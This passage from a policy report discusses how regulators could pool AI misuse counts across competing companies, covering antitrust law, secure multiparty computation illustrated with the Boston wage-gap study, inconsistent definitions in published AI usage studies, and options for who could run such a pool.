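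Illinois goes further with SB 315, which from January 2028 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But an auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to accept whatever records the company offers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create licensed verification organisations, which an article in Fortune (2026) supports as an alternative to companies assessing themselves. If an auditor could lose its licence for relying on records it hadn't tested, it would have a strong reason to insist on choosing its own sample.

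## Combining figures from competing AI companies

A regulator could draw the wrong conclusion from one company's figures even if an auditor had confirmed them all, because people switch between AI services. Suppose a company called Aspen finds 1,000 conversations in April in which someone was preparing a fraud. It bans the accounts and finds 600 in May. Over the same period, the count at its rival Brook rises from 300 to 750. Aspen can truthfully report a 40% fall, but many of the fraudsters may have moved to Brook, since the two companies' total rose from 1,300 to 1,350.

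A regulator who wants a combined figure should ask each company for its number of conversations rather than its number of users. If three companies each have 10 million users in a country, anywhere from 10 million to 30 million people could be using their services there, because the same person may have an account with all three. A conversation normally takes place on one service, so it is counted only once when the companies' figures are added together.

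### Why rivals can't simply swap figures

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep these numbers private. Monthly totals would show rivals each company's market share and whether its latest model was winning customers. A breakdown by industry could reveal a single large client, and a count of successful cyberattacks would show rivals and attackers which company's safeguards were weakest.

Sharing such figures can also break the law. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) explains that competitors can infringe Article 101 of the EU's competition rules just by exchanging information that reduces uncertainty about what each will do next, even without agreeing on a price. Sensitive information includes costs, capacity and plans to enter a market. If a company receives such information from a rival and stays in business, the courts presume that it used the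 information, unless it publicly distanced itself from the exchange or reported it.

Sharing totals usually carries less risk of collusion than sharing each company's figures, and sharing old figures carries less risk than sharing new ones. But even totals can help companies collude when a few of them dominate a stable market. Frontier AI has few large suppliers, though their fortunes change too quickly for the market to look very stable.

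The EU ban does not apply to exchanges that the law requires, but exchanges that officials merely encourage are still subject to it. When the Commission collected mobility data in 2020, it relied on companies to volunteer it. If it asked AI companies for data in the same way and gave them the combined results, the companies would have to make sure for themselves that the arrangement was legal. A law requiring the exchange would remove most of the legal risk, as long as the companies shared only what it required.

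Leaving companies out can also be illegal. The note gives the example of an Irish pool of car insurance claims that helped insurers detect fraud. Its members held 98% of the market, and an insurer without access would have been at a disadvantage. A pool of data on AI misuse could put a small developer at a similar disadvantage if the largest companies refused to let it join.

American law is less settled. The Department of Justice (DOJ) has argued that companies act together, in the legal sense, if they share information expecting their rivals to do the same, according to McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with SOI*. A court can then find a violation if the exchange harmed competition, even without a price-fixing agreement.

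The FTC and the DOJ used to offer companies some safe harbours. Their 2000 guidelines presumed that most collaborations were legal if the participants held no more than 20% of the market, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Their separate statements on health care protected surveys run by a third party, using figures at least three months old from at least five contributors, none of which supplied more than a quarter of any statistic. Other industries relied on that rule too, but a pool of three AI companies would have had too few contributors to qualify. The agencies have withdrawn both the guidelines and the statements, and early in 2026 they asked for comments on what should replace them.

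An exchange of data between competitors can be illegal even if it goes through an intermediary. Agri Stats collected data from meat producers and sold them reports on the industry. The DOJ alleged that these reports helped producers raise prices and cut output, and the case ended in a settlement, according to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*.

In 2026 the legal question became tied to a larger one, whether AI companies may agree to slow down. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request in October as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of having already made such an agreement illegally (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic,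 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

A narrower proposal, more relevant to misuse data, would give an antitrust exemption to AI companies that share information about threats. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced it as a bill in July, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that legislation would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work.

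Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. They were asked about slowing the release of new capabilities, which is far riskier for competition than adding up fraud attempts. They suggested a business review letter, in which the DOJ says whether it would challenge a plan, and this seems enough for a statistical pool. The pool could also publish its totals several months late, when they would be little use for setting prices.

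### Adding numbers that nobody else can see

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The simplest version splits each number into random pieces, called shares, that are meaningless on their own.

Suppose Aspen, Brook and a third company, Cobalt, found 412, 1,305 and 268 fraud conversations in a later month. They agree to do their arithmetic modulo 10,000, keeping only the last four digits of any sum. Aspen splits its count into three shares. It picks the first two at random between 0 and 9,999, here 7,316 and 4,908, and chooses the third, 8,188, so that the three add up to 20,412, whose last four digits are 0412. It keeps the first share and sends one each to Brook and Cobalt. Brook and Cobalt do the same with their own counts.

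| | Share held by Aspen | Share held by Brook | Share held by Cobalt | Secret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Aspen | 7,316 | 4,908 | 8,188 | 412 |
| From Brook | 2,751 | 6,043 | 2,511 | 1,305 |
| From Cobalt | 9,120 | 577 | 571 | 268 |
| Last four digits of the sum | 9,187 | 1,528 | 1,270 | 1,985 |

Each company adds up the shares it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 11,985, and the last four digits give the true total, 1,985. Aspen has received only one share of Brook's secret count, 2,751, which would have been equally likely whatever the count was.

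The companies can add their total numbers of conversations in the same way, which gives the regulator a rate for the whole industry. Pooling also makes it easier to report rare harms. If three companies had each found 30 cases, a suppression threshold of 50 would stop each of them from publishing its count, but their total of 90 would pass. This works only if the companies enter exact counts and apply the threshold after adding them. In 2020 the mobile operators removed their small counts first, so nobody could recover them.

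### The Boston wage-gap study

Boston's city government wanted to measure the pay gap between men and women more precisely than the census could. In 2013 it began planning a study, which it assigned to the Boston Women's Workforce Council. Employers promised to supply payroll data. According to Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity*, more than 50 large employers were involved early on, though they may not all have contributed to the first count.

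*PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) explains that the study then stalled because employers feared legal and commercial trouble if they shared their payrolls. The council approached third parties who might hold the data for everyone, but who also feared lawsuits. The study could go ahead once Boston University offered a system in which nobody would hold a readable copy.

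An employer entered its figures in a spreadsheet through an ordinary web browser, and the software split them into shares. The university's server did most of the computing and stayed online for the whole session, usually two weeks, while employers could submit at any time. The design is "semi-honest", meaning it assumes everyone follows the protocol even if they are curious about the data. The university and the council could have recovered an employer's figures by working together, and employers relied on the threat of lawsuits and ruined reputations to deter both institutions from doing so.

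The first report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned (Brown, *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*). By 2021 the data covered 156,000 people, or 14% of the area's workforce (Boston University, *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*). Besides the public results, each employer could privately see how it ranked against the others, without learning who they were.

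The difficulties were mostly practical. The project took two years to launch, largely because the university had to win employers' trust and build something that non-technical staff could use. Since nobody could inspect the entries, an employer that made a mistake had to notice it and resubmit before the session closed. If a payroll clerk had entered monthly salaries as annual ones, the council might have seen an odd total but couldn't have traced the error. Any new question also needed new code before a session opened, so a forgotten question had to wait for the next session.

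The trend was also hard to interpret. The gap was 23 cents in the first report and 30 cents in both 2019 and 2021, when the Boston Women's Workforce Council (2021) reported no change. It then fell to 21 cents in 2023, which Wojtanik (2023), in *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*, calls the first measured progress since 2016. The 2023 gap was smaller than in the previous two rounds, but only slightly smaller than the original 23 cents. The number of employees covered had also changed greatly, so some of the change in the gap may reflect which employers took part rather than what they paid.

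Massachusetts has since made the voluntary method part of a legal duty. According to Boston University's *From Data to Policy*, a state platform launched in May 2025 uses a newer multiparty system to collect payroll data every year from companies above a certain size. This is probably the best precedent for AI, because the law requires companies to contribute and the cryptography limits what anyone can see.

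### What the arithmetic doesn't solve

The protocol adds whatever numbers it receives. If Brook enters 305 instead of 1,305, the total falls to 985 and nobody can tell which company was responsible. A regulator would still need planted records, log commitments or similar checks at each company before the protocol combines the numbers.

A correct total can also reveal a company's count. With only Aspen and Brook in the pool, the total would be 1,717, and Aspen could subtract its own 412 to get Brook's count. Secure multiparty computation protects the calculation but not the result that the parties chose to disclose (*A Formal Model for Secure Multiparty Computation*, 2023, which uses the Boston study as its example). A pool of three companies is safer, but any two of them could combine their counts to work out the third's.

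Changes in membership cause the same problem. If the pool published a total of 1,985 for all three companies and then published the same month's total without Cobalt, anyone could subtract one from the other to get Cobalt's 268. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) studies this kind of leak in average salaries, including what an observer learns when the same people appear in several calculations.

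Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a contributor's figure. *McFIL* (2023) models a version of the Boston calculation with two contributors, one of whom learns only whether their own figure is below the average. If Aspen could repeat this query with false counts, each answer would halve the range in which Brook's count could lie. Aspen could find any count below 10,000 with fourteen answers. Boston's long gaps between sessions make this impractical, but a pool that allowed daily queries would need strict limits.

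Adding noise helps little here, because it would have to hide a whole company's contribution instead of one user's. At an epsilon of 1, noise large enough to hide a count of 1,305 would leave a margin of error of about 3,900 on a total of 1,985. The companies in a three-member pool therefore have to accept that each will learn something about the others, and choose questions where that does little damage.

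### Why the published shares can't be compared

Pooling also requires everyone to count the same thing, and the companies' published usage studies show how far apart their definitions are.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concern computer programming, compared with 33% of work-related conversations in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. Because the first figure covers all messages and the second only work-related conversations, their ratio doesn't show that Claude's users are eight times as likely to be programming.

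But the two percentages have different denominators. About 27% of ChatGPT messages were for work in June 2025. Even if every programming message had been for work, programming would have made up about 16% of work messages (4.2 ÷ 27). That would reduce the gap from eight times to roughly two. Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of the difference to who uses each product, which is plausible. But the Claude figure also depends on the categories used, since 37% of conversations fall under computing and mathematical occupations, a broader group than programming.

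The table adds Google's study of Gemini image conversations.

| | OpenAI's ChatGPT study | Anthropic's Economic Index | Google's Gemini study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model labelled | one message from each sampled conversation, with some earlier messages for context | conversations that might involve a job task | conversations in which people made or edited images |
| Categories | a fixed list of topics, and separately a US government list of job tasks | the same government list | about 800 groups found in the data |
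| Left out | users who opted out of training, logged-out users, people who gave an age under 18, deleted chats and closed or banned accounts | conversations with no apparent link to a job | all other uses of Gemini, and groups of fewer than 50 conversations |

Suppose someone asks for a recipe and then for a program to scale the ingredients. OpenAI's method could label the exchange as cooking or programming, depending on which message it sampled. Anthropic might leave the exchange out because it isn't related to a job. Google's study would cover it only if the person also asked for a picture of the dish.

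The shares in these studies therefore can't be compared as published, let alone added together. OpenAI and Anthropic could recalculate their shares for work-related use under a common list of tasks, but a regulator couldn't use Google's study to work out what proportion of Gemini use is programming. The Commission's researchers could at least reduce the detail in mismatched travel tables until the tables roughly agreed.

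OpenAI's exclusions are sensible for a study of ordinary use, but they would badly distort a study of misuse. People who defraud others with ChatGPT are more likely than most users to have banned accounts, so the count would omit their conversations.

A regulator would have to define each category and the unit of counting in advance, then have every company run the same version of an openly available model on its own logs. The regulator could first test the model on a few thousand public conversations labelled by hand. The model would still make mistakes, perhaps more on one company's traffic than another's, but no company could choose the classifier that made it look best.

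### What the companies already share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the main information exchange. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The flaws include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

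OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the forum to detect Chinese competitors that train models on the outputs of American ones, as Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April. In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

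These exchanges help companies recognise particular attacks and attackers. The Frontier Model Forum hasn't announced a combined count of how often people misuse its members' models, so a regulator couldn't use the exchanges to tell whether misuse is growing. The exchanges are also easier to defend legally than sharing usage statistics would be. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the US agencies have said sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The forum still wants clearer legal protection for sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

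### Who could run a pool

Somebody has to set the definitions, run the software and decide what to publish. Four kinds of organisation could do this.

| | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | can make every company take part and check its inputs, which also removes most of the competition-law risk | companies may enter low counts if they expect the same office to fine them |
| Statistics office | has long experience of keeping business data confidential and publishing consistent series | can't pass a company's figures to investigators, and may know little about cyberattacks |
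| Industry body | already has contacts, contracts and technical staff at the companies | members control it, rivals may be shut out, and it has an interest in reassuring figures |
| Independent trustee | answers to neither the companies nor the enforcement agency | needs funding and legal protection, and can't compel anyone to contribute |

The industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, could start soonest. It has said it will try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, which would reduce the risk of excluding smaller rivals. But the public would have little reason to trust a falling misuse figure that the companies had defined, calculated and released themselves.

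According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, EU guidelines suggest using trustees for exchanges of sensitive data and say that members of a data pool should see only their own information and the combined results. A university or charity could act as trustee, but the Boston example shows that finding a volunteer can be hard. A trustee can also be liable under EU law if it knowingly helps companies collude.

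Multiparty computation lets a government divide the work of combining companies' figures among several institutions. The regulator could write the definitions, require companies to contribute and inspect how they count, while a statistics office and a university each received one share of every count. Neither could read a company's number without the other's help, and the regulator would receive only the total. If the regulator later suspected that a company had entered 305 instead of 1,305, it would have to investigate that company using its ordinary powers to inspect records.
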